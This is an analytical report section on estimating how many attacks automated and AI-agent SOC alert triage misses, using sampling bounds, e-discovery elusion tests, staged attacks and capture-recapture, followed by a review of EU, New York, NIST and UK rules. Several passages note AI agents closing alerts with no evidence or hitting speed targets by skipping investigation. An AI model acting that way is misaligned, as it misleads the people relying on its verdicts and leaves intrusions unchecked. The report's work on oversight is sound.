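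Suppose a system closed 100,000 alerts and escalated 40 attack alerts. The table shows what a team could conclude from a review that found no attacks, assuming each alert takes ten minutes to review.

| Closures reviewed | Upper bound on the share from attacks | Attack alerts possibly missed | Lowest recall consistent with the review | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 4% | 50 |
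| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 29% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 80% | 5,000 |

If a team reviews a random sample of 300 from 100,000 downgraded alerts and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the downgraded alerts were attacks. The system could therefore still have missed 1,000 attack alerts and caught only 40. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews with no attacks found. That still allows for ten missed attack alerts, which could come from one intrusion or from ten.

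A small random sample of closed alerts can easily miss rare intrusions. Of NCSA's 14.4 million alerts, 1,114 came from successful attacks. If a system had closed them all, a random review of 3,000 closures would still have found no successful attack about 79% of the time. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) warns that sampling can't give a reasonable estimate of a very small percentage. Random review can still rule out a much higher miss rate, and a team that reviewed 100 closures a day could pool 30,000 reviews after 300 days, provided the triage system didn't change in the meantime.

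### Reviewers who miss attacks

The 3/n bound holds only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they catch only a share s of attacks, the bound rises to 3/(ns). In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of attacks when they couldn't see the AI agent's verdict and 54% when they saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict. At those rates, reaching a bound of one in 10,000 would take about 36,000 reviews with the verdict hidden and 55,600 with it shown.

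Reviewers also raise false alarms. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, correct for both kinds of error in disease tests with a standard formula:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The formula that corrects for both works poorly when cases are very rare. If 30,000 closures include three attack alerts and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, they raise about 30 false alarms. A small error in the assumed specificity could reduce the estimate of three attacks to zero or double it. A SOC should therefore investigate every flagged closure fully, which leaves only sensitivity to correct for.

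A SOC can measure reviewers' catch rate by mixing known attack alerts into the review pile. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 90%. A cautious team would use 66%, which raises the required number of reviews to about 45,000. The catch rate may be lower still for attacks that the triage system really missed.

### Elusion testing in legal cases

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over all relevant documents in a lawsuit. Software sets aside most documents as irrelevant, and lawyers normally don't read them. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of these documents to estimate elusion, the share that is relevant. Elusion corresponds to m, the share of closed alerts that come from attacks.

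A decision in a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, published by FindLaw, describes a sample of 2,397 documents from a set of 590,706. Two of the sampled documents were relevant, which suggests about 490 relevant documents in the whole set. Because the sample contained only two, the 95% interval is wide, from about 60 to 1,780.

Low elusion doesn't mean that a search worked. Elusion is one minus the negative predictive value, so it has the same weakness when relevant documents are rare. Grossman and Cormack conclude that "by itself, elusion conveys no useful information". The number of missed documents is meaningful only when compared with the number found.

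Sampling only the discarded pile also misses people's mistakes. The table shows an invented example from *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association for e-discovery specialists.

| Pile | Documents | Relevant documents in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
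| Software discarded unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the last pile assumes the reviewers made no mistakes, and would calculate a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a similar case, a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 people used software to search 45,004 documents. Its check of the discarded pile gave a recall of 100%, but a random sample of all the documents gave 64%. Reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software had learned from those mistakes. The expert who judged the random sample wasn't perfect either. They first marked 73 documents as relevant, then changed ten others from irrelevant to relevant after seeing an AI tool's reasoning. Cameron points out that the AI may have corrected the expert or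 merely persuaded them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), ordered a check that covers all three piles. An expert reads 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone had classified it. According to an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest, courts in two later cases rejected checks of the discarded pile alone and required this method. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter checks, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest.

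A SOC has three corresponding piles: alerts that analysts confirmed as attacks, escalated alerts that analysts then closed, and alerts that software closed. If triage escalates 85% of attack alerts and analysts recognise 85% of those, the SOC catches only 72%. Checking only the alerts that software closed won't reveal the attacks that analysts missed. But the legal method gives much less precise results in a SOC, because attack alerts are far rarer than relevant documents, which made up about 7% of Redgrave's sample.

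### Reviewing riskier closures more often

A team can find more missed attacks with the same number of reviews if it concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. In stratified sampling, it divides closures into groups and reviews a larger share of the riskier groups, which might include alerts on critical servers, alerts of a new kind, and closures where the agent's searches failed or found nothing.

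Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 closures are in the riskier group. These include 40 missed attack alerts, and the other 95,000 include 10. The table compares two ways to use 3,000 reviews, assuming reviewers recognise every attack.

| | Same share of each group | More from the riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in the riskier group | 150 | 2,000 |
| Reviews in the other group | 2,850 | 1,000 |
| Attack alerts found, on average | 1.5 | 16 |
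| Upper bound for the other group if reviewers find none there | 100 | 285 |

The second plan finds about ten times as many attack alerts, but finding no attacks in the sample from the other group gives a looser upper bound on misses. The second plan is the better choice for a team that wants to catch intruders. If the team mainly wants a low upper bound on all misses, it may prefer the first plan, or should at least keep a substantial sample of ordinary closures.

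When groups are sampled at different rates, the team has to estimate each group separately and then add the results. If reviewers check 2,000 of the 5,000 riskier closures and find 16 attack alerts, the estimate for that group is 16 × 5,000/2,000 = 40. Treating all 3,000 reviews as one random sample of the 100,000 closures would give 16 × 100,000/3,000, or about 533, more than ten times the true total of 50.

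Grossman and Cormack also recommend targeted searches of the discarded pile when relevant items are rare and searchers can guess what the missed ones look like. In a SOC, an analyst might search closed alerts for new administrator accounts. Every confirmed attack is useful, but the team can't use the result to estimate how many attacks are in the whole pile because the analyst didn't choose the alerts at random.

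### Published practice in SOCs

Several security companies describe how they sample their own work, but none of the descriptions below includes enough numbers to calculate a bound on missed attacks.

*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel adapted ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. In its example, software processes millions of events a day and sends about 500 alerts to analysts. Inspectors check 20 of the 500, and the day's work passes if they find no more than four defects. If analysts handled 10% of the alerts badly, the day's work would pass about 96% of the time, and if they handled 20% badly, it would pass 63% of the time.

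This is a reasonable way to notice sloppy work, since a defect can be any departure from the process, but it is far too lenient for missed attacks. It also covers only alerts that reached an analyst, so it can't reveal attacks that the software filtered out. Still, if a year of 20 checks a day (7,300 in total) revealed no missed attacks, the bound would be 0.04%, or about 75 of the year's 182,500 alerts.

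Under Wirespeed's stricter rule, which Reynolds describes in *AQL*, a single missed escalation in a sample fails the whole batch, and people then review every case in it. How often this happens depends on the sample size, which Reynolds doesn't give. If one closure in 10,000 is a missed attack, a sample of 100 closures will include a missed attack only about 1% of the time.

Intezer's analysts check a random 5% of all alerts, according to *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025). Tevet, the company's chief executive, cites 95% confidence and a margin of error below 2%. If the margin refers to all alerts, 2% is 2,000 in every 100,000, more than half the roughly 3,810 that Intezer escalates. A 5% sample could support a much tighter estimate. For a million alerts, the sample would be 50,000. If analysts found no missed attacks in it, they could be 95% confident that missed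 attacks made up less than about 0.006% of all alerts. Readers could calculate the actual bound if Intezer published how many alerts its analysts checked and how many missed attacks they found.

The consultancy PwC says teams usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and offers an AI agent that reviews them all. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* also recommends using AI to check all work. Reviewing every ticket removes sampling error, but an AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the triage system will approve the same wrong closures. Teams need to test how many wrong closures it catches, as they would with a human reviewer. Until they have, it is safer to use the AI to pick out riskier closures for people to review.

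### Staged attacks

Staged attacks avoid the main difficulty of random review because the testers know which alerts come from an attack. If triage misses three of 100 independent attacks, its estimated miss rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. A SOC that caught 40 real intrusions could use this rate to estimate the total as 40/0.97, or about 41, so it probably missed one. With a miss rate of 8.5%, it would have missed about four.

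This calculation assumes that triage catches real attacks at the same rate as staged ones. If it misses half of the real attacks and catches 40, it has missed another 40.

Even careful staging can make attacks easier to catch, as SIR-Bench, the Amazon test set, shows. The incident records behind it can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Begimher and colleagues also compressed the timing of the attacks, which would help any system that groups alerts by time. Engineers rejected variations that left too little evidence. That makes sense for a fair test, but a SOC may be most likely to miss real intruders who leave little evidence.

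Testers should include slow attacks, attacks that use ordinary administrative tools, and attacks on machines with poor logging, and should record the stage at which each missed attack was missed. Lang, Berner and Langvik, who stage attacks for the security company TrustedSec, say in *You Had Us at the First Alert* (2026) that alerts sometimes fire but nobody acts on them. If an attack raised no alert, the team needs a new detection rule. If triage closed the alert, the team needs to change triage. If an analyst dismissed the alert, the remedy may be training or a smaller queue.

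### Searching old closures again

A team can recognise some missed attacks after others discover the same threat. For example, a SOC that had closed alerts about the 3CX program could have gone back to them after CrowdStrike reported the attack. Analysts can search closed alerts and stored telemetry for newly reported addresses, files and techniques, and run new detection rules on old records. They then investigate each match and record why triage closed any related alert.

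Every confirmed match is a missed attack alert, so this method gives a minimum count. It can't find attacks that nobody has reported or whose records have expired. Suppose a system closed 734,400 alerts in 90 days and these searches confirm that six were missed attack alerts. If a random review gives an upper bound of one miss per 10,000 closures, the maximum is about 73, so the true number is probably between six and 73.

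Recent months will nearly always look better than earlier ones, because some of their missed intrusions haven't been discovered yet. To compare months fairly, a SOC should count only misses discovered within a fixed time, such as 90 days after the alert was closed. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 data lasted 122 days, so a 90-day count would still leave out at least half of such intrusions.

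### Comparing triage with independent hunting

Threat hunters search telemetry for intruders without waiting for an alert. The British Home Office's guide *Detecting the Unknown* (2020) recommends hunting as a way to find unknown malicious activity. If hunters work independently of triage, the team can also use the overlap between the intrusions found by each to estimate how many both missed.

The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. In an example from ;login: (2015), a computing magazine, someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and releases them. A week later, 6 of 62 frogs in a second catch have bands. If the second catch is typical, the 41 banded frogs are 6/62 of all the frogs, so the pond holds about 424 frogs (41 × 62/6). A correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 377.

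Suppose triage finds 40 intrusions and hunters find 20, with 16 found by both. Triage found 16 of the hunters' 20, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all intrusions, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. Together, triage and the hunters found 40 + 20 − 16 = 44 different intrusions, which leaves an estimated six that neither found.

The estimate is rough because the 80% is based on only 20 intrusions. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 56% to 94%, so the number of intrusions that both methods missed could be anywhere from zero to about 27.

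Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose another 30 intrusions are on routers that send no logs to the SIEM. Neither triage nor the hunters can see them, so the counts remain 40, 20 and 16 and the estimate stays at 50, although the true total is 80. The estimate will also be too low if hunters begin with leads from escalated alerts, because that increases the overlap.

Disease researchers have the same difficulty when one group of doctors reports cases to several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess how the sources depend on each other. A SOC's third source might be reports from customers or the police. But adding sources doesn't help with intrusions that none of them can detect, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in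 a high-income country* cites a warning that the assumption that sources are independent can't be tested directly.

Ge and colleagues solve the independence problem by making the second source a random sample. A SOC could choose machines at random and examine each one thoroughly, whether or not it had raised an alert. It should choose them at the end of the period, so that the selection can't affect triage. Suppose triage found intruders on 40 of 10,000 machines. If investigators examine 500 of the others and find none, up to about 60 more could be compromised. This estimate is less precise than the one from hunting, but more trustworthy if the examination can find intruders that leave no trace in the central logs.

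The same idea can measure reviewers' catch rates. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses it for two inspectors who examine the same items. If one reviewer finds eight attack alerts in a set of closures, another finds six, and four alerts are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6/4 = 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain undetected. Again, the estimate is too low if the same attacks are hard for both reviewers to spot.

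### Drift after an update

All these estimates apply to the system as it was during the test. A new model, prompt or rule can change which alerts it closes, so 30,000 reviews of the old version don't establish a bound for the new one. Performance can also drift without an update as attackers and the company's own systems change.

Before updating its triage system, a SOC can run the old and new versions on the same alerts. Grossman and Cormack compare two document searches by sampling items that both select, that only one selects, and that both reject. The most urgent alerts to review are those that only the old version would escalate. If there are 150 of these among 10,000 alerts, people can review them all in 25 hours and see whether the new version would miss attacks that the old one caught. The SOC still needs to sample the alerts that both versions close, because neither version would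 have shown those to a person.

After the update, the SOC can replay known attack alerts every day. Suppose it replays 20 a day and triage normally misses 5% of them. Five or more misses in one day would happen by chance only about once a year, so five is a reasonable threshold for a warning. If the update raised the miss rate to 25%, the warning would come within two days on average. If the rate rose only to 10%, the warning would take about three weeks.

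Small changes in recall are easier to see over longer periods. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI triage system, tracks recall with rolling averages over several time frames, watches for changes after every update and weights the results by type of alert. Long averages react slowly to sudden failures, so a SOC needs both short and long ones. It also needs to add new attacks regularly to the set it replays, or developers may tune the system to pass that set. For alert filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on earlier alerts, testing on later ones and reporting how performance declines over time.

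### Accepting the remaining risk

The decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable should rest with a named manager who has authority over both the review budget and the systems at risk, not with the vendor or the team that built the triage system. The manager needs the minimum and maximum number of misses, the results of staged attacks by type, and a list of machines and techniques that the tests didn't cover.

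The manager also needs to know the cost of reducing the risk. In the stratified example, reviewing all 5,000 riskier closures would take 833 hours, or about $62,500 at $75 an hour. Reviewers with an 83% catch rate would find about 33 of the 40 missed attack alerts in that group. Reviewing a random 30,000 of all 100,000 closures would cost $375,000 and find about 12 of the 50 missed overall. The random reviews would give a better estimate of the total, but most managers would probably get more security from the targeted reviews and a smaller random sample.

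The decision shouldn't rest on the total alone. Under the order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate document search, but the parties must also consider how new and important the missed documents are. Grossman and Cormack also warn that a search can have good recall and still miss a small but important group of documents. Similarly, a SOC could have high recall because it catches nearly every infected laptop, yet miss every intruder who uses a stolen administrator password.

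The manager's acceptance should expire on a set date, or earlier if the triage system changes significantly. The manager should also reconsider the decision after a confirmed miss on a critical server, even if the total is still below the accepted maximum.

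## What do laws and standards require of automated alert triage?

None of the six sets of rules covered here limits how many attacks alert triage may miss, and none requires a person to approve each alert closure. The EU's rules for digital service providers regulate triage most directly. They require companies to keep false alarms and missed attacks low, respond properly to alarms, and correct earlier decisions when new information appears. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on logging and human oversight, but they probably don't apply to ordinary alert triage. Financial firms in the EU and New York must detect intrusions and keep records, but can largely decide how to sort alerts. The US and UK frameworks are guidance, and only the US draft discusses AI triage in any detail.

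### The EU's rules for digital service providers

NIS2 is an EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health. Most organisations in these sectors follow the national laws that implement it. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detailed requirements for some digital businesses. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, these businesses include cloud and data centre companies, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and managed security service providers, some of which run SOCs for customers.

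The duties are in the regulation's annex, the European Commission's *Technical and methodological requirements referred to in Article 2 of this Regulation* (2024). Points 3.2 and 3.4 matter most for triage. Under them, a company must:

- automate its monitoring as far as feasible, and run it in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives
- make sure that an alarm leads promptly to "a qualified and appropriate response"
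- assess suspicious events using criteria set in advance
- reassess and reclassify events when new information appears, or after a fresh analysis of old information
- keep and back up logs for a period it has chosen in advance, and protect them from unauthorised changes.

These points don't mention AI, but a recital in NIS2 itself says governments should encourage AI and other new technology that could improve the detection of attacks.

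The annex covers monitoring of a company's own network and information systems. A SOC provider's triage platform should count as one of these systems, because the provider uses it to deliver its service. It is less clear whether the monitoring rules cover alerts from customers' networks. A hospital that hires such a provider therefore can't assume the annex protects it, and should put the triage requirements it wants into the contract. Companies that the annex binds must, where appropriate, secure audit rights or audit reports from their suppliers.

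### Minimising two kinds of error

A company can't minimise both false positives and false negatives, because reducing one usually increases the other, as in Chowdhury and Tanvir's test of cost-based thresholds. Many cut-offs could count as minimising errors, depending on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

The European Commission annex gives no figure for either error and no rule for weighing them. The most sensible reading is that a company must choose its balance deliberately and be able to defend it. Point 2.1 supports this reading, because it requires companies to set a risk tolerance and document why they accept any remaining risk. The decision to accept that risk must come from management or someone with the authority to manage risks. A company that kept a vendor's default cut-off without assessing it would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

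A company also can't show that it keeps false negatives low if it never looks for them. The annex doesn't specifically require a review of closed alerts, but point 2.3 requires independent reviews of a company's approach to security. Staff who do these reviews must be outside the line of authority of the area they review, unless the company is too small to arrange this. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would fit well into such a review.

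### Can an automatic closure be a "qualified and appropriate response"?

Suppose an employee logs in from Singapore and triggers an alert. An AI agent finds an approved travel request and a hotel booking, and closes the alert within a minute. Because of how point 3.2 is worded, people could disagree about whether the company has met its duty.

On the permissive reading, an alert closed by software has received a qualified response. The word "qualified" describes the response, not the person who makes it, and the appropriate response to a false alarm is to close it. Software can also apply the predefined criteria that point 3.4 requires. Some automatic actions are plainly responses, such as when NCSA's router blocks suspicious addresses. These rules don't apply to NCSA, which is in the United States, but a reading that ruled out such blocking would make security worse.

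On the strict reading, a person has to be involved. "Qualified" naturally describes the work of trained staff, and point 3.1 requires companies to assign the roles of detecting and responding to incidents to "competent employees". The annex's preference for automation is in the sentence about monitoring, not the one about responses. It is also a little odd to say that a company "initiated" a response when its software took no action.

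The wording seems to me to favor the permissive reading, because the annex mentions people explicitly where it requires them. For instance, independent reviews must be done by "individuals with appropriate audit competence", but the sentence about alarms has no such phrase. The reference to competent employees requires a company to have people in charge of detection and response, but doesn't require them to check every alarm.

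Even on this reading, some automatic closures would not qualify. If an agent closed the Singapore alert because its search for travel records had timed out, it would have no evidence that the login was legitimate. That response would be hard to call qualified or appropriate, whether a person or software made it.

Point 3.4 applies to suspicious events whether or not they set off an alarm, so a company couldn't avoid assessing them by counting something as an alarm only after triage. If it used risk-based alerting, for instance, it would still have to assess suspicious events whose alerts fell below the notification limit.

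ENISA's 2025 technical guidance on the regulation can't settle the dispute, because ENISA states that the guidance isn't legally binding and that companies should consult their national authorities first. Until an authority or court rules, a cautious company would have a person approve the closing of any alert on a critical system, and would document why software may close the rest.

### Correcting a closure

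The duty to reclassify events is clearer and may be more important in practice. If the regulation had applied in March 2023, CrowdStrike's report on the 3CX program would have counted as new information, and a company that had closed alerts about the program would have had to reassess them. The duty also applies when a company reanalyzes information it already had, such as when an audit finds that an agent misread a log.

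To reassess closed alerts, a company has to be able to find its records of them. The annex sets no minimum period for keeping logs, so a company that keeps them for 30 days could comply with the logging rule and still be unable to reassess an alert from two months earlier.

The duties in the annex are relevant to all five kinds of downgrade, although the annex doesn't use that word. The table shows where I think each is most likely to cause problems.

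| Downgrade | Most relevant duty | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower severity | Respond to alarms in time | The alert ranks so low that nobody ever reaches it |
| Merging | Review logs when assessing events | The merged alert leaves out details and the logs are gone |
| Closure | Assess the event, and reclassify it if new information appears | The verdict has no evidence behind it |
| Suppression | Review monitoring procedures regularly | The rule has no owner or expiry date |
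| Discarded telemetry | Choose which assets to log from a risk assessment | The company chose by storage cost alone |

Some duties apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible". Under Article 2 of the regulation, a company that considers such a duty inappropriate or unfeasible must document its reasons.

### Is alert triage high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a regulated product under Annex I. The most relevant use in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

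Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirmed the exclusion. A safety component has to directly protect people or the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft's examples of excluded systems include AI that helps detect unauthorised access and AI that detects suspicious email addresses. Both are similar to alert triage, though neither is a triage system.

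Alert triage at a power company isn't high-risk under the Act, even though a missed intrusion could end in a blackout. The high-risk category covers only AI that itself protects the control systems, and an intruder missed in triage would still have to reach those systems and get past their protections.

The exclusion depends on the word "solely". According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft places cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks outside the high-risk category but includes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns. A utility that used one system for both jobs could lose the exclusion. Even then, the European Commission would apply the high-risk category only if a member state had formally identified the utility as a critical entity.

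Two other routes are possible but narrower. Open Legal Blog Archive's *high risk ai system guidance published* (2026) reports that draft guidance on Annex I lists cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. This could matter for AI built into a product such as a medical device, if the product needs an outside safety assessment, but it would rarely affect a SOC that sorts alerts from office computers and servers. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. That might include a tool that finds insider threats by scoring individual employees, especially if managers use the scores to discipline staff.

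Ordinary alert triage is therefore probably not high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 (Mondaq, *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*), and the examples could change in the final text. The cybersecurity exclusion is less likely to change because it comes from a recital in the Act.

### What high-risk status would add

If a triage system were high-risk, four groups of duties would matter most:

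- **Logs.** Under Article 12, the system would have to record events automatically throughout its life. Its provider and the organisation using it would each have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would cover the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data, but not intrusions as long as those with the BRICKSTORM malware.
- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency that Microsoft's phishing trial appeared to show.
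- **Staff.** Under Article 26, the organisation would have to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Accuracy.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state the level and the measure it used. The Act doesn't set a minimum for triage. A provider might choose overall accuracy, which can be very high for a system that misses most attacks.

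These duties still wouldn't require a person to approve each closure. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match, in most cases, before anyone acts on it, but the EU's legislators didn't extend that kind of requirement to high-risk AI in general.

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the dates from which the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one of the technical standards meant to support these rules, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

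Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, as McCann FitzGerald explains. A vendor that replaced the simple classifier in its high-risk triage software with a language-model agent after December 2027 might well lose the exemption.

A duty to support AI literacy already applies, whatever the system's risk category. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that under the amended Article 4, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A SOC could sensibly teach analysts that an agent may close an alert because a search returned nothing.

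### Financial firms in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies in the EU since January 2025, with lighter rules for some small firms. Article 10 requires them to detect unusual activity promptly and to set alert thresholds and criteria that start their incident response. When these criteria are met, automatic alerts must go to the staff in charge of the response.

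DORA brings people into the process only after an alert meets criteria that the firm sets itself. It doesn't prevent a firm from having software dismiss alerts that fail to meet those criteria. However, criteria that excluded many real attacks would conflict with the duty to detect attacks promptly.

Article 23 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires firms to prioritise alerts so that they can deal with incidents within their own target times, both during and outside working hours. They must record when each unusual activity happened, when they detected it and what type it was, and must protect these records from tampering. Their tools must also raise an alert when log collection is incomplete or corrupted. These alerts are useful for AI triage because an agent can otherwise mistake missing logs for an absence of suspicious activity.

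These detection rules don't mention AI. They also don't require a record of the prompt, searches or reasoning behind a closed alert, although a firm would find it hard to investigate a wrong verdict without one. A firm that hires an outside SOC remains fully responsible for its compliance, so it can't blame the provider's software for a missed attack.

DORA requires tests that can reveal attacks triage would miss. Firms must test their detection mechanisms regularly, and those that authorities select, generally larger or more important ones, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers on the firm's live systems. The testers can then compare their log of the attack with the SOC's records to see whether triage closed any of the alerts. One test every three years is too few for a reliable miss rate, but it can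 reveal a serious weakness.

### New York's rules

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses to monitor users' activity and detect unauthorised access to sensitive information. These duties are set out in its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, which exempts small firms from some requirements.

Large firms, which the regulation calls Class A companies, also need software that detects unusual activity on individual computers and a system that centralises logs and security alerts. The firm's chief information security officer can approve an equally secure alternative in writing. This rule doesn't require firms to triage these alerts in a particular way or to have a person read them. Firms must use qualified cybersecurity staff, who may work for an outside provider.

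Part 500 is more specific about keeping records. Firms must keep audit trails designed to detect and respond to seriously harmful cybersecurity events for at least three years, to the extent that their risk assessment calls for them. Three years would cover even the BRICKSTORM intrusions. An AI agent's searches and verdicts may not count as part of an audit trail, but a firm that relies on the agent to dismiss alerts has good reason to treat them as if they do, because ordinary system logs don't show why the agent closed an alert.

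The regulation's monitoring rules don't mention AI. In an October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity, the department said it was imposing no new requirements and encouraged firms to consider AI for tasks such as reviewing security logs and alerts. New York therefore accepts AI triage in principle, but firms have to judge for themselves whether a particular system meets their existing duties.

### NIST's draft profile

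The US standards agency NIST is writing guidance that deals with AI triage more directly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework is voluntary, and this preliminary draft is not binding. One of the draft's three parts covers the use of AI for defence, including software that separates real threats from noise in large volumes of alerts.

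The draft recommends human involvement at several stages and suggests a priority for each.

| Stage | Recommendation when AI is part of the defence | Suggested priority |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing suspicious events | People supplement the AI's work with their own review | Moderate |
| Estimating an incident's scope | People check the AI's estimate against known facts | High |
| Triaging incident reports | People review and validate | High |
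| Escalating incidents | Reviewers check the AI's classifications and send errors to analysts | Moderate |
| Preserving incident data | Keep the AI's logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains | Moderate |

Most wrong closures would happen at the first stage, before anyone has written an incident report. The high-priority review of incident reports can't catch an attack if software has already closed the only alert about it. The recommendation for the first stage is also vague, because "supplement" could mean that people review every closure or only a sample.

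Megas and colleagues recommend human approval or a policy-based check before AI changes a network or uses special privileges. Their draft makes no such recommendation for closing alerts, although a wrong closure is harder to notice than a faulty network change.

The draft's examples of AI-specific goals have a similar gap. It suggests that organisations aim for fewer false positives and faster triage, but a system could achieve both by closing more alerts without proper investigation. The draft mentions reducing false negatives elsewhere, and the final version would be better if it also made that an explicit goal.

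Some of the draft's other advice is directly useful. It recommends human checks and confidence thresholds that show when an AI's output is reliable enough to act on. It also recommends monitoring whether AI agents remain effective and deciding in advance when to roll back an AI component. But it doesn't specify any threshold values or how often people should check.

NIST's project page for the draft is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a 2026 executive order requires US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in many official documents. In mid-November 2026, the page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft, although NIST had planned to release one that year.

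The next version may be more concrete. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop discussed specific risk-based guidance and example use cases. NIST is also considering changes to its log-management guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that these changes could cover records of where AI data came from and evidence for investigations. Such guidance could help a SOC decide what to save when an agent closes an alert.

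### The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to assess operators of essential services such as energy and water. Government departments use it too. The framework isn't a law, but operators have legal duties to manage security risks, and a poor assessment can suggest that they aren't meeting those duties.

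The framework describes results that an organisation should achieve, with examples of good and bad practice. Organisations following the framework should combine alerts with knowledge of threats and of their own systems to identify incidents that need a response. They should prioritise alerts that affect essential services. They should also test whether they can tell real incidents from false alarms, which would be hard to do properly without checking for missed attacks.

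This framework gives people a larger role than the others do. Good practice includes having monitoring staff with investigative skills who are free to look beyond a fixed process when they suspect an unusual threat. A SOC that let software close nearly all alerts and kept a few people only to handle escalations might find it hard to show that it follows this practice. But the framework doesn't require monitoring staff to see every alert.

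It also expects organisations to protect logs from tampering, or at least to detect changes and trace who made them. Version 4.0, published in August 2025, expanded the material on AI-related risks, monitoring and threat hunting. It still leaves organisations to decide which alerts AI may close.

### Miss rates and human approval

The table compares the rules on the points that matter most for automated triage. The AI Act row applies only if a system is high-risk.

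| Rule and whom it covers | Triage | Human involvement | Logs and correction | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2024/2690: certain digital businesses in the EU | Minimise both kinds of error, and use criteria set in advance | Competent employees have assigned roles | Keep logs for a chosen period, and reclassify events | Not in the triage rules |
| AI Act: providers and users of high-risk AI | State the system's accuracy | People can override and stop the system | Keep logs for at least six months | Yes |
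| DORA: financial firms in the EU | Set thresholds and prioritise alerts | Staff receive alerts that meet the criteria | Record and protect details of unusual activity | Not in the detection rules |
| Part 500: financial firms licensed in New York | Detect unauthorised access, with central alerting at large firms | Qualified staff manage cybersecurity | Keep relevant audit trails for three years | In a separate letter |
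| NIST draft profile: voluntary | Set confidence thresholds | People review AI decisions at several stages | Keep inputs, outputs and decision chains | Yes |
| Cyber Assessment Framework: UK essential services and government | Put alerts in context and test them | Skilled staff investigate | Protect logs and trace changes | General risks |

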